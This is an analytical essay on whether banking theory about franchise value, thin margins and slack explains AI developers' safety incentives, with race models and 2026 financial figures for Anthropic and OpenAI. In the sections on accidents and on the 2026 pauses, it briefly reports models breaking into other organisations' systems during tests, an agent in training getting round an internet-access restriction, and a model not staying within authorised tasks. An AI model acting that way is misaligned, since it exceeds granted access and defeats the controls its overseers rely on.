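*The Deposit Franchise and the Risk-Taking Channel of Monetary Policy* (Duque Gabriel, Li and Uppal, 2025) tested this with confidential Federal Reserve data on business loans of more than $1 million. The data cover 24 large bank holding companies and about 208,000 borrowers from 2015 to 2024, and include the banks' own estimates of each borrower's chance of defaulting within a year.

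To separate the effect of higher rates from that of a changing economy, the researchers used surprises in the Fed's announcements, measured by how futures prices moved in a 30-minute window. After a surprise that raised rates by 1 percentage point, the average estimated chance of default fell by nearly 0.08 percentage points, or about a tenth, and stayed lower for almost two years. Banks with lower betas reduced risk more, and the difference grew over the two years.

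This is one of the more direct tests of the incentive. Studies based on Tobin's q have to separate franchise value from the government guarantee and from investors' opinion of a bank's loans. Duque Gabriel and colleagues instead measured each bank's beta between 1984 and 2014, before any of the loans in the study, and the surprises came from outside the banks. They also compared different banks' loans to the same firm in the same quarter, so differences between the banks' borrowers cannot explain the result. A bank's capital also affected its response, but the effect of its beta remained after they accounted for capital.

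However, a difference between two banks' estimates for the same firm may reflect how they rate the firm rather than how much risk they have chosen, because both face the same chance that it will default. This is less worrying because banks with higher betas later wrote off more of their loans than those with lower betas, and they also increased the share of their assets in the riskiest regulatory category. The result on asset shares comes from comparing whole banks, so it is weaker evidence of cause and effect.

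The test does not settle whether franchise value rises with interest rates. In the researchers' model, higher rates reduce the present value of the gains from risky lending, so low-beta banks become more cautious even if the present value of their deposit profits stays the same.

The study is about credit risk, whereas SVB failed because of interest-rate risk. A valuable deposit franchise can make a bank more careful about its borrowers while encouraging it to buy the long-term bonds that could ruin it. Franchise value discourages a risk only if managers recognize it, and many banks thought higher rates would help them. The franchise must also survive the stress. In Hellmann and colleagues' model, a bank loses its franchise because a gamble has made it insolvent, but in a run like SVB's, losing the franchise can itself make the bank insolvent.

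## Whether the franchise value argument carries over to AI developers

Arguments that competition makes AI developers less careful usually rest on something other than franchise value. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023) sets out one version, in which a single responsible developer is safer than many competing ones because society has more time to understand and regulate what it builds. *Certified Safe* (2024) attributes the lack of care to the enormous reward that developers expect for being the first to build valuable general AI. That is almost the reverse of the banking argument, in which the prospect of large future profits makes owners careful.

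Economists do not appear to have applied the banking literature on franchise value to AI developers. Whether the argument carries over must therefore be inferred from how well each of its premises fits these companies.

### What a developer has to lose

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, listed its shares on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. The offer price of $83 a share valued the company at about $1.5 trillion (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*). The shares ended their first day just above $97 (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*).

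One can make a rough estimate of Anthropic's franchise value by subtracting its cash from its value at the offer price. Anthropic had $131 billion in cash when it published its prospectus, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. It then raised about $105 billion from the offering and a private share sale. Subtracting both leaves about $1.26 trillion, or 84% of the company's value. Some of that reflects other assets, but Anthropic relies on other companies for its computing infrastructure, so most of it is probably the value of expected future profits. In a bank with capital of 8 and a franchise worth 2, the average that Demsetz and colleagues found, the franchise accounts for only a fifth of the share value.

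Most of Anthropic's franchise value must come from growth it has not yet achieved. According to Mowshowitz, the company's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, or about $67 billion at a yearly rate. Even if half of that were rent and continued forever, it would be worth only about $340 billion at a 10% discount rate.

A lead in AI can also disappear quickly. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), an analyst note for investors, puts the half-life of leads on performance tests at six to 12 months. In the first section, a rent of 3 a year was worth 60 because it lasted forever. If the rent halved every year after the first payment, it would be worth about 5.5.

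A franchise can last longer if customers find it hard to leave. Garicano and Saa-Requejo, in *Three theses on AI value capture*, doubt that AI developers' customers do, since a company that buys access to a model can switch to another by changing a setting. Narayanan and Kapur, in *Up the Stack*, agree that the models are nearly interchangeable, but expect developers to escape this problem by selling products and services built around them. An AI system that has accumulated a customer's documents, working habits and past conversations is much harder to replace than the model inside it.

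Developers may not find this easy. Narayanan and Kapur point out that much of the relevant data sits in other companies' software, and that experienced buyers will insist on being able to take their data elsewhere. In Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026), one chief executive calls the risk that businesses will switch to cheaper models "existential". PitchBook, by contrast, considers Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, deeply embedded in customers' systems.

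A valuable franchise restrains a company only if the people who run it care about that value. Anthropic's seven founders own about 10% of the company, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026), so they have nearly $150 billion at stake. But the company must also balance shareholders' financial interests against those of the people it affects and a stated public purpose, according to its *Form S-1* (2026), the prospectus for the listing. That could make its managers more cautious than the franchise-value argument predicts, or more willing to race if they believe the public is better off when they win.

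### Whether an accident would destroy the franchise

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computer systems during tests. If such incidents destroyed franchise value, we would expect customers and investors to have left.

Few seem to have done so. Anthropic's revenue was 45% higher in the third quarter than in the second. Growth had slowed, which Mowshowitz blames mainly on rivals' better models, though he also mentions complaints about how Anthropic retains customers' data. Investors then bought its shares at a price above the range it had first proposed. If Mowshowitz is right, Anthropic lost more business by falling behind technically than it did because of the incidents.

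The legal and political response has been limited too. A coalition of advocacy groups is suing Anthropic and other developers for allegedly building models they knew could cause catastrophic harm, as Moran (2026), in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*, reports. In September, six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits. The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, notes that the accord has no penalties and does not limit how fast they develop AI. (Li Gan is not the Gan who studied Texas thrifts.)

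These incidents are a weak test of the premise. They did far less damage than the accidents that worry safety researchers, and customers leaving one of the two companies would not have found a cleaner record at the other. A much worse accident might still destroy a developer's franchise.

A serious incident at one AI developer might also destroy the franchises of developers that had nothing to do with it. Anthropic warned investors that a serious incident at any frontier developer could lead to a public backlash and sweeping regulation, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) suggests that an "AI Three Mile Island" could devastate the whole industry. If so, a developer's caution protects only part of its franchise, because the developer cannot control what its rivals do.

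### Who bears the losses

An AI developer has no deposit insurer, but its owners have limited liability, so people harmed by an accident would bear any losses beyond what the company can pay. Unlike uninsured depositors, people who have never dealt with the developer cannot demand compensation for the risk or take their business elsewhere.

Suppose Anthropic, valued at $1.5 trillion, caused an accident that did $2 trillion of damage, and courts held it fully liable. If the accident also wiped out the company's future profits, the owners would lose the whole $1.5 trillion, but the victims could not collect those profits. If the company had only its $236 billion in cash, they would recover about 12% of their losses. A large franchise can therefore give owners a strong reason to avoid an accident without providing the money to compensate its victims.

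The big developers can probably pay for smaller accidents. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* finds little evidence that they are "judgment-proof", meaning too poor to pay for the harm they cause. But Anthropic concedes that it may be unable to get enough insurance, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

A developer that can pay for all the harm from an unsafe release may be liable for only part of it. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) model this situation in *AI Safety and Competition*. They point out that a developer also receives only part of the benefit, since customers often value AI at more than they pay for it. Suppose the developer pays for $20 of every $100 in damage and the rest of society bears $80, four times as much. If customers' gains are also four times the developer's profits, a monopolist has the right incentive when deciding when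 to release its technology. Competition can still lead two such firms to release too early.

A government rescue would affect incentives only if it protected the shareholders. Schneier and Sanders argue in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* that the state should take over the two developers if they fail, but should not reward their executives or investors. Owners who expected such a takeover would still have a franchise to protect, but they would have less reason to be careful if they expected to keep part of it, as the shareholders of Continental Illinois did.

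West Hawaii Today's *We may face another ‘too big to fail’ scenario* (2024) compares AI developers with a bank that regulators spent billions to save, but it does not discuss what the bank's owners had to lose. Anthropic has since committed to spend nearly $900 billion on computing, according to The Korea Times. Suppliers that depend on this spending would have a reason to lobby for a rescue if Anthropic got into trouble.

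### What outsiders can see

The premise that outsiders cannot fully see a firm's risks carries over easily to AI developers. A developer can use a powerful model internally for months before anyone outside can test it, and outsiders may not know what precautions the developer took.

In one respect the problem is worse than in banking, because an AI developer may not know whether it has chosen the gamble, whereas the owners in Hellmann and colleagues' model do. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that AI could advance beyond the company's ability to evaluate new models. A valuable franchise would then protect the developer no more than it protected Silicon Valley Bank.

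### When caution can cost a firm its franchise

The two industries differ mainly in what happens to a careful firm. In the bank model, a prudent bank is certain to keep its franchise, even if a rival that gambles takes some of its deposits. An AI developer that delays releasing a model to test it further may lose its place to a competitor that doesn't. In Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to improve AI, a kind of progress it also describes as hard to control.

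A small change to the no-gambling condition shows how much this matters. The extension is only an illustration. It does not come from the banking literature, and its numbers do not describe any real developer. Let σ be the probability that a cautious firm keeps its franchise from one year to the next. As before, a firm that gambles survives with probability θ. It stays cautious if

θ(γ − r) − (α − r) ≤ (σ − θ)δ(α − r)/(1 − δσ).

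When σ is 1, this is the original condition. The table uses the earlier margin of 3 points, discount factor of 0.95 and 90% chance that the gamble succeeds.

| Chance of keeping the franchise if cautious (σ) | 100% | 99% | 98% | 95% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain this year from gambling | 3.30 | 3.30 | 3.30 | 3.30 | 3.30 |
| Value today of still having the franchise next year | 57.0 | 47.9 | 41.3 | 29.2 | 19.7 |
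| Expected loss of franchise value from gambling | 5.70 | 4.31 | 3.30 | 1.46 | 0 |
| The owners' choice | Cautious | Cautious | Almost indifferent | Gamble | Gamble |

A firm prefers to gamble once σ falls below about 0.98, meaning that it expects to lose its place by being cautious more than about once in 50 years. This holds even though the gamble has a one-in-ten chance of ruining it every year.

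Part of this effect arises because the franchise may not last. Even if a cautious firm were no more likely to be displaced than one that had gambled successfully, its franchise would be worth less than a permanent one. In that case, restraint would disappear once the yearly risk of displacement rose above about 3.5%. AI developers may well face a higher risk than that. However, a company can lose the lead on a performance test without losing its business, and it can fall behind for a few months and recover.

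Under the extended condition, a more valuable franchise makes a firm more careful only if caution is a good enough way to keep the franchise. If σ is 95%, a firm with a margin of 3 points gambles, but one with a margin of about 6.1 points does not, because it has more to lose. If σ is 85%, the cautious firm is more likely to lose its franchise than the gambler is, so doubling the margin from 3 points to 6 raises the net benefit of gambling from about 4.0 to 4.5.

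Customer lock-in could therefore have opposite effects at different times. A developer whose customers already find it hard to leave can delay a release without losing many of them, which raises σ. But before customers have chosen a supplier, the prospect of locking them in makes arriving first more valuable. Choi and colleagues treat switching costs as one source of the first-mover advantage that can cause premature releases. Hellmann and colleagues' ceiling on deposit rates has a similar drawback, because it attracts new banks.

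When one firm's accident harms the others, restraint can weaken even if caution brings no competitive disadvantage. Suppose a failed gamble by either of two firms destroys both franchises. If the rival is cautious, gambling brings an expected loss of 5.70 in franchise value, so a firm that would gain 3.30 from it stays cautious. If the rival gambles every year, a cautious firm keeps its franchise with probability 0.90 and a gambling one with probability 0.81. The expected loss from gambling then falls to 1.77, which is less than the gain, so the firm gambles too. Either both firms are cautious or both gamble, much as in Repullo's model of banks.

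### Models of AI races

Formal models of AI development mostly start from the prize for winning rather than from an existing business. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1, and its score is its capability minus s. The team with the highest score wins. Its AI is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

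If no team knows how capable any team is, including itself, each chooses

s = μ/(en),

or complete safety if this exceeds 1. Here n is the number of teams, e measures how much a team dislikes another's success, and μ measures how much capability varies. Cutting safety slightly raises a team's chance of winning by 1/μ for each unit, and winning is worth se more than losing to a rival. It also makes the team's own AI more dangerous, but this matters only if the team wins, which has a probability of 1/n.

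When μ and e both equal 1, the chance of a disaster is 50% with two teams and 80% with five. If e falls to 0.5, two teams take no risk, but the chance of a disaster with five is still 60%. Each team's payoff comes all at once, so no team has a continuing franchise to protect, and the closest equivalent is its chance of winning. A team that will probably lose has little stake in how safe its own AI would be, just as a bank with a thin margin has little stake in its future.

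*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) similarly found that human players who were behind chose unsafe development more often. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes a race game of this kind, in which an unsafe move advances a company by 1.5 steps instead of 1 but raises the chance that it loses everything it has earned, including any prize. Players who are behind may have less to lose, but unsafe moves also help them catch up, so the result does not show which motive explains their choices.

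More competitors make the race more dangerous in several later models as well. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, studies firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. As the industry splits into more firms, resources shift from safety to speed. Above a critical market size, firms race even though achieving artificial general intelligence has a negative expected value for them. In the bank model, by contrast, a firm can always keep a safe profit.

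Li Gan estimates how much of the pressure to race comes from the prize for winning. In his calibration, three competing developers take 18 months to go from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses all human experts. If all three limited the computing power they devote to research to a common level, this would take 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 4%. A catastrophe destroys every developer's stake, but each developer considers only its own loss when deciding how fast to proceed.

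Removing the contest for the prize closes more than 90% of the difference in catastrophe risk if it is removed before this disregard for others' losses. When he averages over both orders of removal, the contest accounts for 65%. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, its share is 44%. These figures depend heavily on his assumption that the contest is strong enough to make developers choose the racing speed he starts with. They indicate how strong the contest has to be if developers race that fast, but they are not evidence that it is that strong.

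*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) contains the closest formal equivalent to franchise value. In its model, two firms earn profits continuously, and a disaster would end both firms' profits for good. A disaster is possible whenever the more advanced firm's AI is ahead of a safety threshold, which rises at a fixed speed. Each firm can race, pause or choose any speed in between.

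Suppose that both firms' profits grow by 10% a year if they race, and by 5% if they pace development to match safety. Pacing is better for both if the yearly hazard from racing is above 5%. But each firm also gains by getting ahead of the other, so they may race even when both would be better off pacing. When the hazard is low, the firms race. At intermediate levels, either racing or pacing can persist, depending on what each firm expects the other to do. When the hazard is high enough, only pacing can persist.

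Firms in this model are more willing to be careful when they value future profits more, as in the banking argument, and when safety progress is faster. They can also watch each other and respond, so a firm that stops being careful cannot count on its rival to keep pausing. This makes restraint possible in a race. The extended no-gambling condition leaves out that possibility by treating σ as fixed.

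Whether firms should know more about each other depends on this ability to respond. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, with two teams and the numbers above, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67% when teams learn their own capabilities, and stays at 67% when they also learn each other's. The teams choose their safety levels only once, so they mainly use the information to judge when cutting safety will benefit them. Fudenberg and Koh find that hidden progress makes pacing harder to sustain, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. Fudenberg and Koh's result seems more relevant to the industry today, since developers release new models repeatedly.

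Competition can also delay releases. In Choi and colleagues' model, a developer may wait for its rival to release first so that it can learn from what goes wrong. The firms can end up waiting longer than would maximise their joint profit, especially when their technologies are similar and testing before release is unreliable.

Both Fudenberg and Koh's model and *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) treat the speed of safety progress as given. They can show when a firm will slow down, but not whether a firm with a valuable franchise would spend more on safety research.

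### Customers in the place of borrowers

The competition-stability view depends on borrowers choosing safer projects when loans are cheap. An AI developer's customers also decide how to use what they buy, and careless use can cause harm that damages the developer. But the price of AI does not affect them the way an interest rate affects a borrower.

Higher loan rates can push borrowers toward risk because they don't repay if their projects fail, but a customer pays for AI whether or not its project works. Suppose the firm in the earlier lending example uses its own money. After paying 4 for AI, it earns 11 from the safe project and expects to earn 0.4 from the risky one. If the AI costs 8, those figures fall to 7 and −3.6. The safe project is better by 10.6 at either price, so the higher price doesn't give the firm a reason to switch to the risky one.

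Prices could still affect safety in other ways. A customer with high AI costs earns less, so it has less to lose from an accident of its own, and it might also switch to a cheaper model. Garicano and Saa-Requejo compare a popular Chinese model that cost $1.15 per million output tokens (the units of text a model produces) with an Anthropic model that cost $25. At those prices, a company that generates a billion tokens a month would pay $1,150 instead of $25,000. If the cheaper model had weaker safeguards, competition that lowered the price of the better-protected one would make customers safer. But lower prices could also encourage companies to use AI for more tasks with less human checking. Which effect is larger is an open empirical question.

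Similarly, *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) finds that cheaper computing power can make AI safer or more dangerous, depending on whether safety or performance improves faster as developers use more of it.

Competition among an AI developer's customers may be more clearly helpful. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models a developer that supplies several competing businesses with AI that carries risks such as toxic output, misuse and misinformation. Competition generally leads these businesses to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit. But the developer may invest too little, because the businesses keep part of the value that a safer AI model creates.

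## Thin margins, slack and safety spending at AI developers

A valuable franchise may make an AI developer want to be careful, but careful work also takes resources. Slack is the money, staff, computing power or time that a firm has beyond what it needs to keep its competitive position. A firm can have either slack or a margin without having the other.

| | Loss-making firm | Profitable firm |
|---|---|---|
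| Revenue | 10 | 17 |
| Running costs | 14 | 14 |
| Profit | −4 | 3 |
| New computing needed to keep up with rivals | 2 | 6 |
| Cash at the start of the year | 30 | 3 |
| Cash left at the end of the year | 24 | 0 |

The loss-making firm has just raised money from investors. It uses up 6 a year, so it could carry on for five years, or for three if it also spent 4 a year on safety. The profitable firm must spend all its profit and remaining cash on new computing to avoid falling behind.

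Slack in one resource doesn't always provide slack in another. A developer with spare money can buy more computing power only if suppliers have some to sell, and it cannot use money to recover a month in which a rival has moved ahead.

### Paying for safety out of profits

Higher profits give an AI developer's owners more to lose and the company a larger buffer against losses, as they do at a bank. They also leave the company more to spend on safety, an effect mostly missing from the banking models.

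A firm may not need profits to spend money on safety. Suppose a safety measure costs 100 now and will save the firm 120 in accident costs a year later. A firm that can borrow at 10% will owe 110, so the measure is worth paying for even if the firm has no profits. A firm that has to pay 25% will owe 125 and will skip the measure unless it has spare money of its own. Thin margins should therefore reduce this kind of spending mainly at firms that struggle to raise money. They won't affect measures that protect only outsiders, because no firm, however rich, gains from paying for those.

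The best-known test, *Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose, 1990), studied 35 large American passenger airlines between 1957 and 1986 and found that less profitable airlines had more accidents and minor incidents, especially among the smaller airlines. Small airlines probably borrow on worse terms, so this fits the idea that they lacked the money for safety. But the owners of an unprofitable airline also have less to lose, and the correlation is consistent with both explanations.

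The study also does not show that competition caused accidents. For about two-thirds of those years the Civil Aeronautics Board controlled fares and routes, so airlines' profits often differed for reasons other than competition. When Congress ended these controls in 1978, many people feared that the airlines' good safety record had depended on them. In a review of the research, Rose describes their reasoning, which was that airlines unable to compete on price had competed on service instead, and safety might have been part of that service.

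In a later study of 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007, Madsen found a more complicated link between finances and safety. Airlines were safest when their finances were either much better or much worse than in the recent past, according to a summary by his university, BYU. For every 10% by which an airline's results differed from its profit goal, in either direction, an accident was 7% less likely. So an airline that aimed to earn $100 million and earned $80 million or $120 million would have been roughly 14% less likely to have an accident than one that hit its target.

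The two findings can both be true, because Rose compared levels of profit and Madsen compared each airline's profit with its own goal. An airline close to its goal may be able to reach it through small savings that nobody thinks of as safety cuts. If so, a company with healthy profits could still take more risk in a quarter when it is close to meeting investors' expectations. That would matter to AI developers as they go public.

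Cohn and Wardlaw (2016) come closer to isolating the effect of money in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*. Using several methods to separate changes in a firm's finances from other changes, they found that workplace injuries rose with debt and after unexpected drops in cash flow, and fell after unexpected increases. They also found that injuries substantially reduced a firm's value. Firms short of cash therefore seem to have cut safety measures that would have paid for themselves, as one would expect if they could not raise the money.

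Nuclear power provides contrary evidence. When American electricity markets opened to competition, utilities with regulated prices sold about half of the country's reactors to independent power producers. Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared the sold reactors with the others, before and after the sales. Safety did not get worse at the sold reactors, and by some measures it improved.

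One likely reason is that a reactor earns nothing while it is shut down. If a one-gigawatt reactor sells power at $40 per megawatt-hour, each lost day costs its owner $960,000. A regulated utility could often recover such costs from its customers, but an independent producer could not. Federal inspectors also watched both kinds of owner. However, no American reactor had a major accident in those years, so the study had to rely on lesser events. An owner who prevents costly shutdowns may not do as much to prevent disasters that will probably never happen.

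AI developers resemble the reactors' owners only if unsafe models interrupt their income, and the break-ins of 2026 did not noticeably interrupt it, as the previous section showed. Developers would have to be short of money to resemble the firms that Cohn and Wardlaw studied.

Even where profits could pay for safety, managers may prefer to spend them on something else. De Nicolò, for example, found that banks with higher economic rents also had higher operating costs. AI developers are more likely to spend the money on rapid growth than on comfortable offices. Who controls the spending may matter as much as the amount. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a trust whose trustees have no financial stake in the company can elect most of its directors. But in Mowshowitz's reading, the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

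### What the two largest independent developers earn

Anthropic's finances are now public. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, filed its listing documents confidentially, so its figures come from press reports.

| Third quarter of 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $16.96 billion | $10 billion |
| Growth since the second quarter | 47% | about 50% |
| Operating result | −$0.57 billion | not published |
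| Adjusted operating result | $2.5 billion | −$10.9 billion |
| Adjusted operating margin | 15% | −109% |
| Where the figures come from | Unaudited accounts in a stock-market filing | Investor documents, as described by the press |

The adjusted results leave out some costs. OpenAI's figure excludes $2.6 billion of pay in shares, according to unnamed people cited in 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026). Including it brings the operating loss to about $13.5 billion. Jin's *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion* reports that The Wall Street Journal saw the investor documents. The Information reported the same loss, citing an unnamed source, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026).

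The two revenue figures aren't fully comparable. Anthropic counts all sales made through cloud companies, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some of them, according to *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026). In October, OpenAI also put its yearly revenue rate at about $50 billion, $20 billion less than it had told investors a month before, as Landymore (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*.

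Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter. In *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, Rijo (2026) attributes the third-quarter operating loss mainly to two items. Anthropic rented $5 billion of computing power at short notice, which costs much more than capacity booked years ahead, and it recorded a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching its employees' donations. Without that charge, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. The widely reported net loss of $23.29 billion is a poor guide to the business because most of it came from a rise in the accounting value of notes that convert into shares.

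Both companies lost much more relative to revenue in 2025. Anthropic had an operating loss of $8.06 billion on revenue of $4.59 billion, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*. OpenAI spent $34 billion and took in $13 billion, according to a Financial Times report that Stan (2026) describes in *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*.

An operating loss is different from cash burn, which is how much a company's cash shrinks, not counting new funding. Mowshowitz calculates that Anthropic had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026. It had used only about $10 billion of the $141 billion it had raised since its founding. OpenAI's losses suggest that it is burning cash quickly, but they do not show how much, because it pays some of its costs in shares and may pay others later.

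### How much of the money is already spoken for

After its share sale, Anthropic had more than $230 billion in cash. By the definition above, only the part it does not need to keep up with rivals counts as slack. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that the company has purchase and lease commitments of about $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing, with $69.8 billion due within 12 months. The amount due within 12 months is slightly more than a year's revenue at the third-quarter rate, $67.8 billion.

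About $447.5 billion falls before December 2030, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3*. Spread evenly, that would be roughly $105 billion a year. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* puts the full total slightly higher, at $900.9 billion, based on a later version of the prospectus. It also mentions another $150 billion to $175 billion of planned spending whose amounts are not fixed.

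Anthropic's agreements with SpaceX's AI subsidiary, worth up to $120.5 billion, allow either side to cancel with 90 days' notice after early 2027, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*. But Anthropic must largely pay its minimum commitments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft whether or not it uses the capacity. About 80% of its revenue in the first half of the year came from customers who pay according to use, and many of them can use less. Anthropic therefore has fixed costs and uncertain income, so it has more need of a large buffer and can treat less of that buffer as slack.

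Computing power is scarcer at Anthropic than money. The company says it has consistently had more demand than it could serve. It usually books capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss*, so the cash it spends now mostly buys computing for at least a year later.

### What developers spend on safety

Neither company publishes a total for safety spending. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing in the first half of 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that at least $5.93 billion of this went on training, research and the company's own use of its models. Anthropic does not disclose how it divides computing between these uses or how much goes to safety research. A safety total would also be hard to define, because training a model to follow instructions makes it both safer and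 easier to sell.

In July 2023, OpenAI made a promise that outsiders could have checked. *Introducing Superalignment* announced a team to work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people, and pledged 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured by then, to be used over four years. The promise was smaller than it sounded because it did not grow with the company. If OpenAI's computing power increased tenfold, the same amount would be 2% of the new total.

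OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, less than a year later, after both of its leaders resigned. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that the team had at times been "struggling for compute". Fortune, citing unnamed sources, reported that month that the team had never received the promised share and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests. In August 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune that OpenAI's staff working on the safety of very advanced AI had fallen from about 30 to 16. His count excludes staff who work on the safety of current products.

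This episode is weak evidence about thin margins. OpenAI was losing money, but investors were eager to fund it, and it was expanding its computing power quickly. The team seems to have lost out to other teams in competing for scarce computing power inside a growing company. A higher margin would not necessarily have helped, because product teams would have wanted the additional computing power too.

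Anthropic's accounts show a computing bill of $9.9 billion for the third quarter, so a similar promise of 20% would cost it about $2 billion today, or four-fifths of its adjusted operating profit. That looks almost unaffordable given its margin, but its cash could cover such spending for more than 28 years if it had no other use for the money.

However, computing used for safety research costs a developer more than its invoice price. In the first half of the year, Anthropic spent $2.38 billion on serving customers and earned $16.29 billion in revenue from it, or about $6.80 for each dollar spent. While customers want more computing than Anthropic has, moving a dollar's worth from them to safety research could lose the company several dollars of revenue. The loss is probably below $6.80, because the next customer is likely to pay less than the average one and sales partners take a cut. Taking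 computing from the training of new models would not reduce revenue this quarter but could leave the company behind its rivals.

Some safety measures reduce revenue directly. Anthropic estimates that 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion, came from customers it later found to be breaking its rules. It keeps earning from such customers while it investigates them, so faster enforcement would reduce its revenue. Some of them were probably rivals using its models' answers to train their own models, in which case removing them would also protect Anthropic's franchise.

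### The pauses of 2026

Both companies slowed their own work in 2026, after their models had broken into other organisations' systems, even though a race would be expected to remove spare time before any other kind of slack.

In August OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks on models it meant to release. OpenAI also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, as it explained in *Path to Astra* (2026). In September it paused all other training, and all work involving tools, on its most capable models. Press Trust of India reported that an agent in training had got round a restriction on internet access. Reuters then reported, citing The Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a new version of its flagship model, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised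 tasks in internal tests.

OpenAI was losing more than a dollar for each dollar of revenue and trying to catch up with Anthropic among business customers, yet it was evidently able to stop for a while. This contradicts the strong claim that thin margins make caution impossible. It fits the idea of slack better, because investors were covering OpenAI's losses. According to *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал*, the company was completing a funding round that valued it at $1.25 trillion.

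Competition may still have affected OpenAI's decisions, despite the pauses. OpenAI acted after incidents that had attracted investigators and the press, and it might have done much less if nobody had been watching. It also had a commercial reason to act, because an AI system that exceeds its instructions is a bad product to offer business customers. Meanwhile, OpenAI kept competing. In October it released GPT-6.1 Terra at half the price of two other models in its range, and it cut the prices of its latest models to gain customers. The pauses may have been as long as safety required, or only as long as OpenAI thought it could pause without losing too much business.

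Anthropic suspended some cybersecurity tests, reassigned engineers, and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. These environments are simulated settings in which a model practises tasks. Separately, it delayed the first stage of training an advanced new model by more than a month to improve its protection against theft.

The delay to the new model is the clearest case of a developer giving up time at the frontier, and it came when Anthropic's growth had slowed and rivals had improved. But preventing theft protects the company's franchise as well as the public, because a thief could sell access to the copied model or use it to catch up. Anthropic had engineers it could reassign, but the reassignment does not show what work they left undone. When computing is scarce, pausing training also costs less than it seems to, because the company can use some of the idle capacity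 to serve customers.

Anthropic's written policy is less reassuring. The company had earlier promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that under the version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that took effect in February 2026, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is the most direct evidence that competition limits caution at a developer, since the company made the link itself. However, the exception depends on Anthropic's lead rather than its margins, so a richer Anthropic without a lead would be no more obliged to pause.

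A few months later, Anthropic acted more cautiously than its policy required. After the share sale, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the company would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident its systems were safe, according to Hindustan Times. He added that its stronger financial position strengthened this resolve. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic will not slow frontier development alone and expects the rest of the industry to join in. Both accounts are consistent with delays that do the business little harm. A delay long enough to lose Anthropic important customers would be a better test, but no delay in 2026 was clearly that long.

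As AI speeds up research, such delays may put a developer further behind its rivals. Anthropic warns in the amended prospectus that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically faster progress due to AI. If AI doubled every developer's research speed, a three-month pause would let a rival make as much progress as a six-month pause would have before. Faster research could also help with safety, but Anthropic warns that its models' capabilities may advance more quickly than it can develop and validate safeguards, as *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* reports.

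### Counterparts of capital rules and rate ceilings

The closest counterpart to a bank's capital requirement would be a rule that developers set money aside, or buy insurance, for the harm their models might cause. A reserve would give the owners more to lose from an accident, as capital does, and unlike Anthropic's future profits, it would still be available afterward to compensate the victims.

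The reserve would have to be out of reach of other creditors. A bank regulator would not accept money that the bank had already promised to someone else. Anthropic has more than $230 billion in cash, but it must pay suppliers almost $70 billion within a year, and any part of that not covered by revenue would have to come out of the cash.

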